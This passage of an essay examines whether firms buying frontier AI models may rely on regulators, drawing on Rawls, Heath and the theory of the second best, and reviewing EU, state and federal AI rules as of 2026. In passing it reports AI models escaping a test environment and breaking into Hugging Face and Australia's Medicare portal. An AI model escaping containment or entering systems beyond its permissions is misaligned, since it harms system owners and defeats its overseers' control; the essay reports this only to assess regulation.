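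Cheng prefers to answer Cohen by appealing to freedom. Rawls's citizens don't have to justify their way of life to society, so one may become a monk, another a political activist and a third an entrepreneur with a passion for money. Free people will disagree about how to live, and Rawls thought only an oppressive state could keep them all committed to one comprehensive outlook. This is a good argument against forcing an egalitarian ethos on everyone, but it is less effective against Cohen, who hoped people would adopt the ethos freely.

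A more damaging reply is that individual choices can't secure background justice. Suppose the surgeon accepts a pay cut and other surgeons follow. Some medical students then become dentists instead, and in twenty years poor patients wait longer for operations. The difference principle compares the lifetime prospects of people in different social positions under whole systems of rules, so the surgeon can't apply it by considering only her own pay. Porter reports that Scheffler describes a "modern predicament" of this kind, in which a society has complex institutions and no feasible rules of personal conduct would guarantee fairness, even if everybody followed them.

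This shows that an ethos can't replace institutions, but personal choices may still matter. Cohen can still say that someone who knows how to make things fairer with a reasonable sacrifice has a reason to do so. The reply works because the surgeon doesn't know whether her sacrifice would help, so it is weaker the more a person can foresee.

### From fair shares to protection from harm

Rawls's division of labour was never meant to transfer to the state the duty not to harm or injure others. Rawls included this duty among people's natural duties. According to *Natural duties* (Mandle and Reidy, 2015), people owe these duties to persons generally, whatever institutions they share, and the rules of institutions don't define their content. Whether $80,000 is a fair salary depends on what other people earn, what they pay in tax and what opportunities they had, but none of this affects whether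 a cyclist has broken a pedestrian's leg.

Arthur Ripstein, a professor of law and philosophy at Toronto, uses another of Rawls's ideas to explain why. Rawls held that society must give citizens fair shares of goods such as rights, opportunities and income, and that citizens are then responsible for how their own lives go. Ripstein argues that this makes sense only if people also take responsibility for what they do to one another. Suppose a shopkeeper runs her business sensibly for thirty years and then loses it because another company's AI agent deletes her records. It would be absurd to tell her that her life is her own responsibility. She is bearing a loss that someone else should bear, and she has the same complaint whether she was rich or poor.

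Ripstein therefore thinks that private law, which governs dealings between citizens, is partly independent of the pursuit of fair distribution. He thinks Cohen and Murphy misread Rawls by focusing on only some of the institutions Rawls cared about. Murphy (2012), in a chapter with the same title as his earlier article, instead reads Rawls as putting contract and property law into one structure with taxes and judging them together. The dispute matters for lawyers, but a buyer gains little from Murphy's reading, because the natural duty not to injure people doesn't come from the legislature, even if the legislature may shape liability law to suit its distributive aims.

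The duty also protects people whom Heath's theory does not, such as outsiders who bear uncompensated harm because model A is the efficient choice. On Ripstein's account, the outsiders could still object that the firm was enriching itself at their expense, or at least ask it to repair the damage. But the duty can't forbid every risk, so somebody has to decide which risks are reasonable. A bakery's delivery van might hit a child, for example, but nobody concludes that bakeries must stop delivering bread.

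### Is catastrophic risk a matter for institutions?

That need for a decision favours leaving catastrophic risk to institutions. Suppose a provider has a million customers, whose payments together fund research with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million, or $100 per customer if we divide it evenly. None of the customers has injured anyone in particular. Ripstein explains that a court hearing an injury claim must decide whether this particular plaintiff may recover from this particular defendant, but if the disaster happened, no court could match one customer with one victim. The customers look more like the farmers in the valley, whose innocent sales added up to something none of them could see or control.

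Separate customers would also struggle to set a standard. One bank might demand a month of safety tests and another three, and neither could say whether the remaining risk was acceptable to the people exposed to it. Rawls wanted public rules to be clear, simple and intelligible, which a thousand private purchasing policies would not be. Preventing catastrophe is also arguably part of background justice, because a disaster that brought down courts and elections would destroy the conditions for fair agreements.

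The institutions may have to be international. Porter reports Scheffler's view that anyone who wants to apply principles like Rawls's globally must show that there is a problem that neither individuals nor separate states could solve by following the norms that already apply to them. Catastrophic AI risk might be such a problem. A country could regulate its own providers carefully and still be harmed by a model that another country had honestly judged safe enough. This strengthens the case for international rules, but it makes the buyer's permission harder to use, because a buyer would need to know that those rules were in force.

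However, harm spread thinly is still harm. A factory that gives each of ten million people a one-in-a-million chance of cancer would cause ten cases on average, though nobody will ever know who the victims are. Few people would let its manager ignore those cases until a regulator set an emissions limit. The manager, unlike the surgeon, also knows which way to act, because lower emissions mean fewer cases.

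The firm choosing between A and B is in the manager's position, because the invented case stipulates that buying B would avert $300,000 of expected harm. It can't claim that the effects of its choice are too hard to foresee. Cheng's reply from freedom doesn't help it either. Rawls let the entrepreneur pursue money without justifying that ambition to anyone, but not by injuring people. The two best replies to Cohen thus defend people who don't try to make society more equal, but not people who knowingly endanger strangers. A real firm usually knows much less than this one, and to that extent it can use the surgeon's excuse.

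Speed limits suggest how institutions and the duty not to harm fit together. Drivers can't each choose their own limit, so a public authority sets one, and a driver who keeps to it on an ordinary road has usually done enough to meet that duty. On a road without a limit, drivers still have a duty not to run people over, so they have to judge a safe speed themselves. This can be difficult on a country lane, but it is easy outside a school when children are leaving.

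Someone in a country with no income tax can't work out what her fair tax bill would have been or where to send the money. Without institutions, it is mostly unclear what a duty of fair distribution requires, but the duty not to harm still clearly applies in some cases. A firm that knew its own use of model A would do $300,000 of damage to strangers would be like a driver speeding past a school. A customer whose subscription funds a small part of a provider's dangerous research is more like someone who buys a ticket from a bus company whose drivers speed on other routes. The passenger hasn't run anyone over, and the duty not to injure people doesn't clearly forbid buying the ticket.

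## Whether regulators of frontier AI do the job the argument assigns them

Heath and Rawls both make a buyer's freedom depend on what institutions actually do. So the argument for the buyer's permission succeeds only if its second premise, that institutions protect outsiders adequately, is true of regulators as they are in December 2026. The main rules to check are the European Union's AI Act, safety laws in a few American states, a presidential order and an international declaration. Most are too new to have much of a record.

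### Five tests

Nobody can count the harms that regulators of frontier AI ought to stop, because the worst ones haven't happened. (A beach with no drownings may have a good lifeguard or a calm sea.) It is easier to check whether a regulator has what it would need to do the job, and the argument suggests five tests:

1. Coverage: the rules apply to the serious harms, including those that come from a provider's own research.
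2. Sight: the regulator can find out what it needs to know, soon enough to act on it.
3. Penalties: breaking the rules costs a provider more than it saves.
4. Price: liability or charges make providers pay for the harm they do, so that the harm shows up in what buyers pay.
5. Independence: the regulator can act against the companies it oversees without depending on them or playing favourites.

The tests of coverage, sight and penalties specify what it would mean for Rawls's regulations to be "in force". The price test reflects Heath's concern with externalities. Independence matters because a regulator could have all the powers it needs and never use them.

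Doing well on one test can partly make up for doing badly on another. For example, if a provider had to pay for all the damage it caused, the regulator could manage with fewer inspectors. This doesn't work for catastrophes, because a company worth $20 billion can't pay for a $100 billion disaster. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it too little reason to prevent one, and somebody has to inspect the company beforehand.

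### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, unless they release the model under a free and open-source licence. This exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

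These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a provider with $20 billion in yearly revenue, 3% is $600 million. If that provider saved $5 million by skipping tests, even a 1% chance of the full fine would mean an expected loss of $6 million, more than it saved.

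The AI Office has started to use its powers, though with a step well short of a fine. On 24 August it sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions about systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers before the Office, reads the requests as a sign that the Office expected companies to have used the one-year grace period to prepare.

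It is less certain that the Office can find out enough about what companies are doing. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from the company's blog. The break-in happened shortly before the Office's new powers took effect, so it wasn't a fair test of them, but it does show how much the EU had been relying on companies to volunteer bad news.

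The Act also exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. An internal model such as the one that got into Australia's Medicare portal may therefore fall outside the Act, even though being unreleased does not make it any safer for the people whose systems it enters.

As for price, the Commission's fines punish breaches of the rules, whether or not anyone was hurt, and the money doesn't go to victims. A revised EU directive on product liability does more here. It treats software as a product and lets people claim for injuries and some other losses from defective software without proving that the maker was careless. It is due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. A person injured by a faulty model might recover from its provider, but someone who lost a place in a gym class probably couldn't.

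### What the Act requires of buyers

The Act gives some of the work to "deployers", meaning firms and public bodies that use AI in their activities. In an example from 高, a shop that uses cameras to read customers' facial expressions and choose advertisements must post a notice saying so. Deployers must also label deepfakes and any AI-written text that they publish to inform people on matters of public interest. These duties have applied since 2 August.

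Firms that use AI for purposes such as screening job applicants will later face heavier duties, including following the provider's instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the system. EU lawmakers have postponed these rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. National authorities will do much of the enforcing, but by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be the contact point.

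So a European buyer can't say that safety is entirely someone else's job, because the statute makes part of it the buyer's. A defender of the buyer's permission can reply that lawmakers considered what firms that use AI should do, gave them a share, and left out any duty to prefer a careful provider. On this view, a firm that does its share has done what the division of labour assigned to it. But that reply depends on regulators and providers doing their shares, because lawmakers gave buyers a small one on the assumption that they would.

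### Safety laws in the American states

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026 that also requires annual independent audits, according to the accounting firm KPMG. All three laws require large providers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state.

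*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains why California lets companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the claims. Companies have most of the expertise, governments don't yet know which precautions work, and rules written too early might lock in bad ones. This is a sensible way to learn, but it also means that a provider largely sets its own standard. A provider that promises few tests and runs few may have broken no rules.

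The laws cover very large disasters. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the RAISE Act counts a risk as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or badly hurt at least 51 people or do over $1 billion of property damage. The $300,000 of harm from model A would not qualify. If it consists of many small losses to strangers, no single incident comes close to the threshold. If it stands for a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $300 million, the possible loss is still less than a third of the $1 billion required.

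SB 53 also did not cover a real event, the OpenAI break-in. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. In one respect, however, the state laws cover more of what happens inside companies than the AI Act does. New York's reporting rules (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*) provide for summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from a provider's internal use of its models, and California has a similar provision.

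New York will require incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Twelve weeks passed before OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach, so a 72-hour deadline would be a great improvement. But New York counts a loss of control as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and the breach apparently injured nobody, so the deadline probably wouldn't have applied.

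New York is also still assembling the staff who will read the reports. Its AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), and the attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. There are decent reasons for this, such as to avoid revealing security holes, but it means the regulator may know that a provider has had six bad incidents while the provider's customers do not.

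The fines are small. California's limit is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate, *Violations*, 2026). A provider with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $3 million about every 80 minutes. Another section of New York's law may be a stronger deterrent. It bars large providers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and losing access to New York would hurt a provider far more than the fine.

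Neither state does much about price. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that SB 53 lost its liability provisions before it passed, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) found state bills in general moving away from liability and towards transparency. Victims can still sue for negligence under ordinary law, but they would have to show that the provider was careless and that its carelessness caused their loss, which is hard when the evidence is on the provider's servers.

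### The threat of federal pre-emption

Federal law has not yet overridden, or pre-empted, SB 53 or the RAISE Act, though the Trump administration has spent a year trying to discourage such laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these attempts. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as pre-empted where it conflicts with federal rules. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no such authority.

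Pressure can weaken a state law without a court overriding it. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement. EPIC said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have caused the change, since Colorado politicians had doubts about the original act, but they must have made it harder to keep.

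Congress could go further with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from a Republican and a Democrat that would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers about risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those subjects make up most of the California, New York and Illinois laws. In November the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed a version that would let more protective state laws survive. Both parties' leaders will reconsider the bill when Democrats take over the House in January. As introduced, it would leave states free to regulate deployers and users and to set conditions on their own purchases, so buyers might face new legal duties even if providers don't.

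### The federal framework and the export controls

The main federal measure is an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework in which providers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using a secret test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence.

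The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that such a scheme leaves gaps if major providers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The order also deals mostly with cybersecurity and includes little about models that mislead their users or help somebody make a pathogen.

Events soon made "voluntary" look doubtful. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them until July. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Egan (2026), a former State Department legal adviser, called the controls unprecedented. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal think tank, called the episode chaotic. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's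 request, and opened the model to everyone only after officials approved.

In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, published by Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result de facto licensing. The administration finished its framework in August and has refused to publish it, so outsiders don't know which models it covers. Its legal basis is also in doubt. An essay in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that courts would quickly stop any attempt to run a permit scheme that no statute authorises.

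The June episode is the best evidence that federal officials can block a frontier model. No American state has done anything comparable. But the episode gives buyers little to rely on. A firm that finds GPT-5.6 on sale can infer that officials chose not to block it, but can't tell what they tested, what they would have tolerated, or whether they would have treated a competitor's model the same way. Rawls's division of labour requires people to be "secure in the knowledge" that the rules are in force, and a secret framework can't give anyone that security.

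International commitments add little so far. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Call might become firmer, as some environmental declarations have, but for now a provider that broke its promise would face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

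### Governments that buy what they regulate

Governments regulate frontier AI and also want to use it. They are in a similar position to a town council that runs the only bus company and also inspects the buses. Passengers might wonder whether the council would fail a bus on a holiday, when it needs that bus in service.

The conflict between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic is the clearest case. Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the department would not accept those limits. According to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration has been fighting in court since then to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic.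 (Adam Conner wrote both this article and the one in Lawfare, so they represent one critic and not two.)

The department has a respectable argument that in a democracy, elected governments decide how armed forces behave, and that a company that dictates terms to an army is taking over a public decision. Anyone who thinks safety is a job for institutions should take this argument seriously. But the department was acting here as a customer that wanted fewer restrictions on a product, not as a neutral institution, and it had powers that no other customer has.

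The mixture of roles also makes later decisions hard to interpret. When Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June, it may have been protecting the public from a dangerous tool, punishing a company that had defied the Pentagon, or both. Conner accepts that the restriction may have been legitimate. The June order makes this worse by letting the director of the NSA, which is part of the Department of Defense, decide which models count as frontier.

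Government buying can also serve safety. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable, steerable and controllable. A government that tests models for its own use learns things a regulator needs to know. That helps people outside government only if the officials who find a fault are willing to disclose it, even when the officials who want the model would prefer to start using it.

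### Lobbying and the appeal to the rules

AI companies have worked to weaken the rules that their customers are supposed to rely on. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, that bill required yearly independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $200 million in computing, the fines could have reached $20 million and then $60 million. SB 53 requires no audits, allows 15 days for reporting incidents and limits fines to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that lawmakers weakened even this bill after industry lobbying, and that late amendments reduced the number of employees the law protects if they report dangers.

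The final RAISE Act is also softer than the version the legislature first passed. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that providers no longer have to publish a safety plan before releasing a model and that the fines are lower. President Trump abandoned a stronger draft of the June order hours before he was due to sign it. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says he reportedly did so after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns.

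This weakens the appeal to the rules, though not equally for everyone who makes it. A buyer who points out that a purchase is legal is treating legality as a sign that someone competent and impartial has judged the risk acceptable. If providers shaped the law, legality partly reflects their own assessment of themselves. The appeal is especially weak when it comes from a provider that lobbied against audits and now tells a worried customer that the law doesn't require any, or from a buyer whose trade association did the lobbying. Both violate Heath's rule against opposing regulation that corrects market failures. A buyer who took no part can still appeal to the law, but with less confidence.

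Lobbying doesn't prove that a rule is bad, either. Critics of SB 1047 said that its threshold, based on computing power, might capture routine work and miss smaller dangerous models. They had a point, and an article in Tech Policy Press warns that companies can train just below such a threshold, or make a model more capable afterwards without crossing it. Lawmakers need to hear about these problems, and most of the people who understand them work for AI companies or soon will. Of the contributors to the Carnegie report on SB 53, one author has since moved to Anthropic, another now works for the California office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. None of them need have done anything wrong, but it is hard for a regulator to stay independent of the companies when so few people understand the subject.

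### How much oversight there is

John Bailey defends the present system in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He thinks mandatory transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules could and because transparency holds providers to their safety commitments. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, goes further and argues that the government already tests frontier models rigorously with providers' voluntary help. It warns that a compulsory checkpoint would become a political weapon. The government's use of export controls against Anthropic seems to support that warning, but it happened without a compulsory checkpoint, so keeping the system voluntary didn't prevent the problem.

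On the other side, Benifei and Wiener, who helped write the European and Californian laws, both said in 2026 that they had missed something important. In their Carnegie report, Ziosi and coauthors support SB 53 but call it a first step, and say California still needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller information about serious incidents. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, apparently agrees that the state needs more. He and a state senator have introduced a bill to put "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

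The critics have the stronger case on the second premise. Bailey may be right that transparency is the best policy for 2026, but it could still leave outsiders poorly protected. The premise is more plausible for everyday harms, where older laws on contracts, privacy and computer crime already apply to both buyers and providers. It is least plausible for catastrophes and dangerous research inside companies, where the buyer's permission depends most on regulators. The EU comes closest to meeting the tests, so a buyer there has more excuse for relying on the regulator than a buyer in Texas, though the same model may be on sale to both.

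| Test | European Union | California | New York (from January 2027) | US federal government | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Broad for models on the market; exempts research before release | Mainly catastrophes | Mainly catastrophes | Mainly cyberattack capabilities | Serious risks, with no common limits |
| Sight | Strong powers, small staff | Incident reports within 15 days | Incident reports within 72 hours; office still hiring | Up to 30 days' access if the provider agrees | Outside testing "where appropriate" |
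| Penalties | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; no operating without a filing | None in the order; export controls at officials' discretion | None |
| Price | Partial, under new product liability rules | Ordinary lawsuits only | Ordinary lawsuits only | Nothing added | Nothing added |
| Independence | Fairly good, with political pressure to delay | Mixed; lobbying narrowed the law | Mixed; providers help to fund the office | Poor; a major buyer decides in secret | Poor; providers are signatories |

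## What the market-failures approach demands when regulation falls short

The rules on frontier AI leave outsiders poorly protected against catastrophes and against dangerous research inside companies. Heath gives the law the first chance to correct a market failure, and where the law fails, he expects people in the market to restrain themselves. For the firm choosing between models A and B, this means paying $200,000 a year more than any statute requires. Several of Heath's critics doubt that a theory built on the benefits of self-interest can justify asking for this.

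### Law first, then restraint

Heath thinks the state can correct a market failure in several ways. It can enforce property rights, so that a factory has to buy a river owner's consent before polluting. It can also let victims sue, limit pollution directly, or pay for things that markets undersupply, such as roads. Law has an advantage over conscience because it also binds a firm's competitors.

Heath calls the law "a somewhat blunt instrument". Governments often know too little to write a good rule, and enforcing one can cost more than the harm it prevents. *On the Origin, Content, and Relevance of the Market Failures Approach* (Moriarty 2019) gives the example of advertising to children, which might be wrong under Heath's theory even if no legislature could draft a workable ban. Where regulation is impractical, Heath wrote in 2014, people "should behave as though market conditions were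 perfectly competitive".

Suppose that buying A wastes $100,000 a year, and that a regulator would have to spend $500,000 a year on inspectors to prevent it. A sensible legislature would leave the purchase legal. But the firm could prevent the waste without inspectors by buying B. The legislature allows A because inspectors are expensive, and that gives the firm no reason to buy it. Many things are legal for this kind of reason, so a buyer is mistaken to say "if it were wrong, they would have banned it."

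The gaps in AI rules also have less respectable causes, such as lobbying, but Heath asks the same of the firm whatever the cause. It should still treat A as if its price included the $300,000 of expected harm, and buy B.

### Excuses and permissions

Heath admits that a firm following all his rules while its rivals ignored them "would be quickly eliminated from the marketplace". He still thinks the rules apply to that firm, because other people's failure to meet their obligations "does not undo the obligation for everyone else". If all of a firm's competitors exploit a loophole, "this does not make it right to do so", but the firm may have a reasonable excuse for acting wrongly.

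Someone with a permission does nothing wrong, whereas someone with an excuse does wrong in circumstances that make blame unfair. A driver who parks in a visitors' space while visiting has a permission. A driver who stops across a fire exit because he is having a heart attack has an excuse, but the exit is still blocked and somebody should move the car. Similarly, a firm with an excuse for buying A is still endangering strangers. It should switch to B once the pressure eases, and it has a strong reason to support a law that would also bind its rivals. The buyer's permission is a bolder claim, because it implies that the purchase needs no excuse.

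*When is "Everyone's Doing It" A Moral Justification?* (2015) is more lenient than Heath. It proposes five conditions under which the spread of a bad practice can justify joining in. Under those conditions, the purchase would be right, not just forgivable. But it is hard for the firm to argue that everyone is doing it while some of its rivals are buying B.

Heath's excuse depends on competitive pressure, so only some buyers can claim it. Suppose the firm makes a profit of $150,000 a year, all its rivals use A, and its customers would leave if it raised its prices. Paying $200,000 more for B would turn the profit into a $50,000 loss, and the firm would eventually close. It has about as good an excuse as Heath's theory allows. A bank that makes $2 billion a year would earn back the $200,000 in under an hour, so it has no such excuse.

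Heath may exaggerate the pressure of competition. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) argue that intense competition doesn't change how profitable suppliers behave if they care about the consequences of their actions, though it may lower the standards of non-profits and highly ethical suppliers. A firm that buys AI is usually a supplier to somebody else, so this result suggests that only a fairly small group of scrupulous firms with thin margins can use competition as an excuse.

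Individual subscribers mostly can't use the excuse, because paying five dollars a month more for a careful provider won't put them out of business. A freelance translator competing with other translators is closer to the struggling firm. A health ministry has no competitors. It might say that the $200,000 would pay for nurses, which is a serious point, but then it is weighing one public duty against another and has to defend the choice as right.

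Whether an excuse holds also depends on the size of the harm. English law accepts a threat of death as a defence to theft but not to murder. Heath's example of an excuse is a regulatory loophole, and that excuse would be hard to extend to a purchase that the buyer knew might help cause a mass killing.

### The theorem of the second best

Economics provides a deeper objection to Heath's rules. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a proof that when a market can't meet one of the conditions for efficiency, meeting more of the others may make matters worse. The best achievable outcome may involve breaking several of them.

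The proof relies on how markets affect one another. In an efficient economy, the value that buyers place on one more unit of each good equals the cost of making it. Suppose something prevents this from being true of coal. The best outcome still possible must satisfy that extra constraint, which also involves other goods because the value of coal depends on how much oil and gas people use. The value of those goods should therefore be somewhat above or below their cost, by an amount that depends on how they interact with coal. The original rule still holds only for goods that don't interact with coal.

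Moriarty illustrates the theorem with a government that subsidises coal, oil and natural gas. All three subsidies are imperfections, because they make these fuels too cheap compared with solar power. If the government ended only the coal subsidy, people might burn more subsidised oil. The government might do better to add another imperfection by subsidising solar power as well.

Careful buyers of AI could face a similar problem. Suppose that a strict provider causes $20,000 of expected harm per contract each year, a fairly careful one causes $50,000 and a careless one causes $300,000. None of them pays for the harm. The fairly careful provider has 100 customers, of whom 40 care about safety and 60 look only at price. The 40 move to the strict provider, which cuts expected harm by 40 × $30,000, or $1.2 million a year.

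The provider they left must now spread its fixed costs, including its safety team's salaries, over 60 customers. It raises its price, and ten of the 60 go to the careless provider. This adds 10 × $250,000, or $2.5 million, in harm to outsiders. The 40 buyers moved to protect outsiders, but the net effect is that outsiders are $1.3 million worse off.

The mistake would not have happened in an ideal market, because the careless provider would have had to pay for the harm it caused, and its price would have been too high to attract the ten customers. Even in an imperfect market, it would not have happened if only four customers had gone to the careless provider. Expected harm would then have risen by $1 million, less than the $1.2 million that the careful buyers had saved. To predict whether four customers will leave or ten, the careful buyers would have to know something about the other customers,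 because the theorem does not settle it.

### Whether Heath's rules survive the theorem

Heath's case against Friedman relies on this theorem. Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, uses it against Heath. Real markets don't meet all the conditions for perfect competition, and meeting as many of the remaining conditions as possible is not the way to the most efficient result. Steinberg concludes that Heath's approach provides no substantive ethical guidance.

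Moriarty largely agrees, and notes that the philosopher Christopher McMahon proposed a very similar theory in 1981. McMahon accepted that his theory described an ideal market and had "only indirect relevance" to most real business.

Heath anticipated the problem. He replies that the theorem rules out "big sweeping generalizations" about efficiency but doesn't make efficiency unimportant, so moral reasoning in business has to look at particular cases. He suggests starting with single transactions, since people don't normally make a deal unless it leaves them better off. On this view, a firm is a kind of custodian of resources that exist to satisfy human needs, and it does wrong when it uses them in ways that make the economy as a whole poorer. The conditions for a perfect market become rules of thumb for spotting profits that a firm probably shouldn't make.

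Moriarty finds this unconvincing. Two producers who secretly fix a high price still benefit everyone who buys at that price, or those people wouldn't buy. So looking at single transactions can't explain why price fixing is wrong. Heath could reply that price fixing harms society as a whole, but the theorem applies to society as a whole, and one more imperfection might help. He could also say that his rules usually work, which may be true but needs evidence, and Moriarty says Heath offers none.

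Moriarty recommends testing the rules one at a time. A rule against false advertising would probably do well. A rule requiring firms to tell their trading partners everything might do badly, because drug companies and market researchers would have little reason to discover information they had to give away.

Moriarty's argument is the stronger one, but it doesn't help a buyer who wants model A. Buying on price and quality alone is also a general policy, and the theorem gives no reason to think it is efficient in an imperfect market. *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* argues that, on realistic assumptions, there is no general presumption in favour of any specific policy, including leaving things as they are.

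The buyer may even be worse off, because if the theorem undermines Heath's appeal to efficiency, it undermines the exemption from everyday morality as well as the restraints. The buyer then has to answer to everyday morality, which forbids the purchase. A defender of the exemption can rightly say that real markets do a great deal of good despite their imperfections, but the same kind of rough evidence also supports a rule against imposing costs on other people.

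Switching theories may not avoid the difficulty. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends the theorem from economic policy to abstract principles about how a society should be. If the extension works, someone who derives duties from an ideal of a perfectly just society faces the same question about what to do when part of that ideal is not met.

Moriarty sees two ways to repair Heath's approach. The first is to keep efficiency as the aim and tell people to do whatever achieves it, so the rules last only until research finds better ones. The second is to keep the rules even when they don't lead to efficiency, so they need a new justification. Marc Cohen and Dean Peterson (2019), in *The Implicit Morality of the Market and Joseph Heath’s Market Failures Approach*, favour something closer to the first. They think the good that markets do justifies them, and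 that people should weigh this good against other moral considerations instead of treating efficiency as nearly the whole of business ethics.

The theorem largely doesn't affect the choice between A and B, because the $300,000 is stipulated to be the whole difference that the purchase makes to outsiders, including the effects of any customers a provider gains or loses as a result. Real buyers don't have such a figure. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, argues that practical policy advice needs narrower aims than the welfare of the whole community. Narrower aims might also suit buyers, who have a better chance of working out whether a purchase will hurt particular people than whether it will make the economy more efficient.

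### Too demanding or not demanding enough

Endörfer and Larue take the problem of knowledge further, arguing that Heath's approach either requires people to know things nobody can know or requires very little of them.

A firm that dumps waste in a river and aims at full efficiency must find out how much pollution is worth having, which depends on what everyone downstream would pay for cleaner water. Only a perfectly competitive market would reveal those prices, and the firm needs the rule because it isn't in one. A buyer of AI faces the same difficulty with worse data. If a real firm's best guess is that A would add between $20,000 and $5 million of expected harm, the $200,000 saving falls inside that range, so the firm can't tell whether buying A is efficient. Mejia and Mass add that few business people have the training in economics and philosophy to recognise an objectionable market failure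 at all.

Heath could adopt a weaker standard and ask only that deals benefit both sides. The contract for A passes that test because the provider makes a sale, the firm saves $200,000, and the people who bear the $300,000 are not parties to the deal.

Heath doesn't go this far, because he keeps his ban on exploiting market failures. But Endörfer and Larue ask what justifies the ban once he has given up on full efficiency. A monopolist who overcharges exploits a market failure but still leaves each customer better off than if there were nothing to buy. Heath also allows his rules to be weakened in stages when too few people comply. He doesn't explain which problems justify moving to the next stage, so Endörfer and Larue fear that enough stages would lead back to business as usual.

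The charge that Heath demands too much knowledge is strongest in cases like the river, where the efficient amount of harm is hard to find, and weaker where one option is clearly worse. Someone who doesn't know the ideal level of lead in paprika can still tell that grinding old paint into it is a bad idea. If the firm's guess about A ranged from $1 million to $5 million, it could be wrong by millions and still know that it should buy B.

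### Why markets fail, and what ethics can do about it

According to Endörfer and Larue, Heath also says too little about why market failures arise. They distinguish three sources:

- Moral failure: people know they are exploiting a market failure and don't care.
- Epistemic failure: people want to behave well but lack the information to do so.
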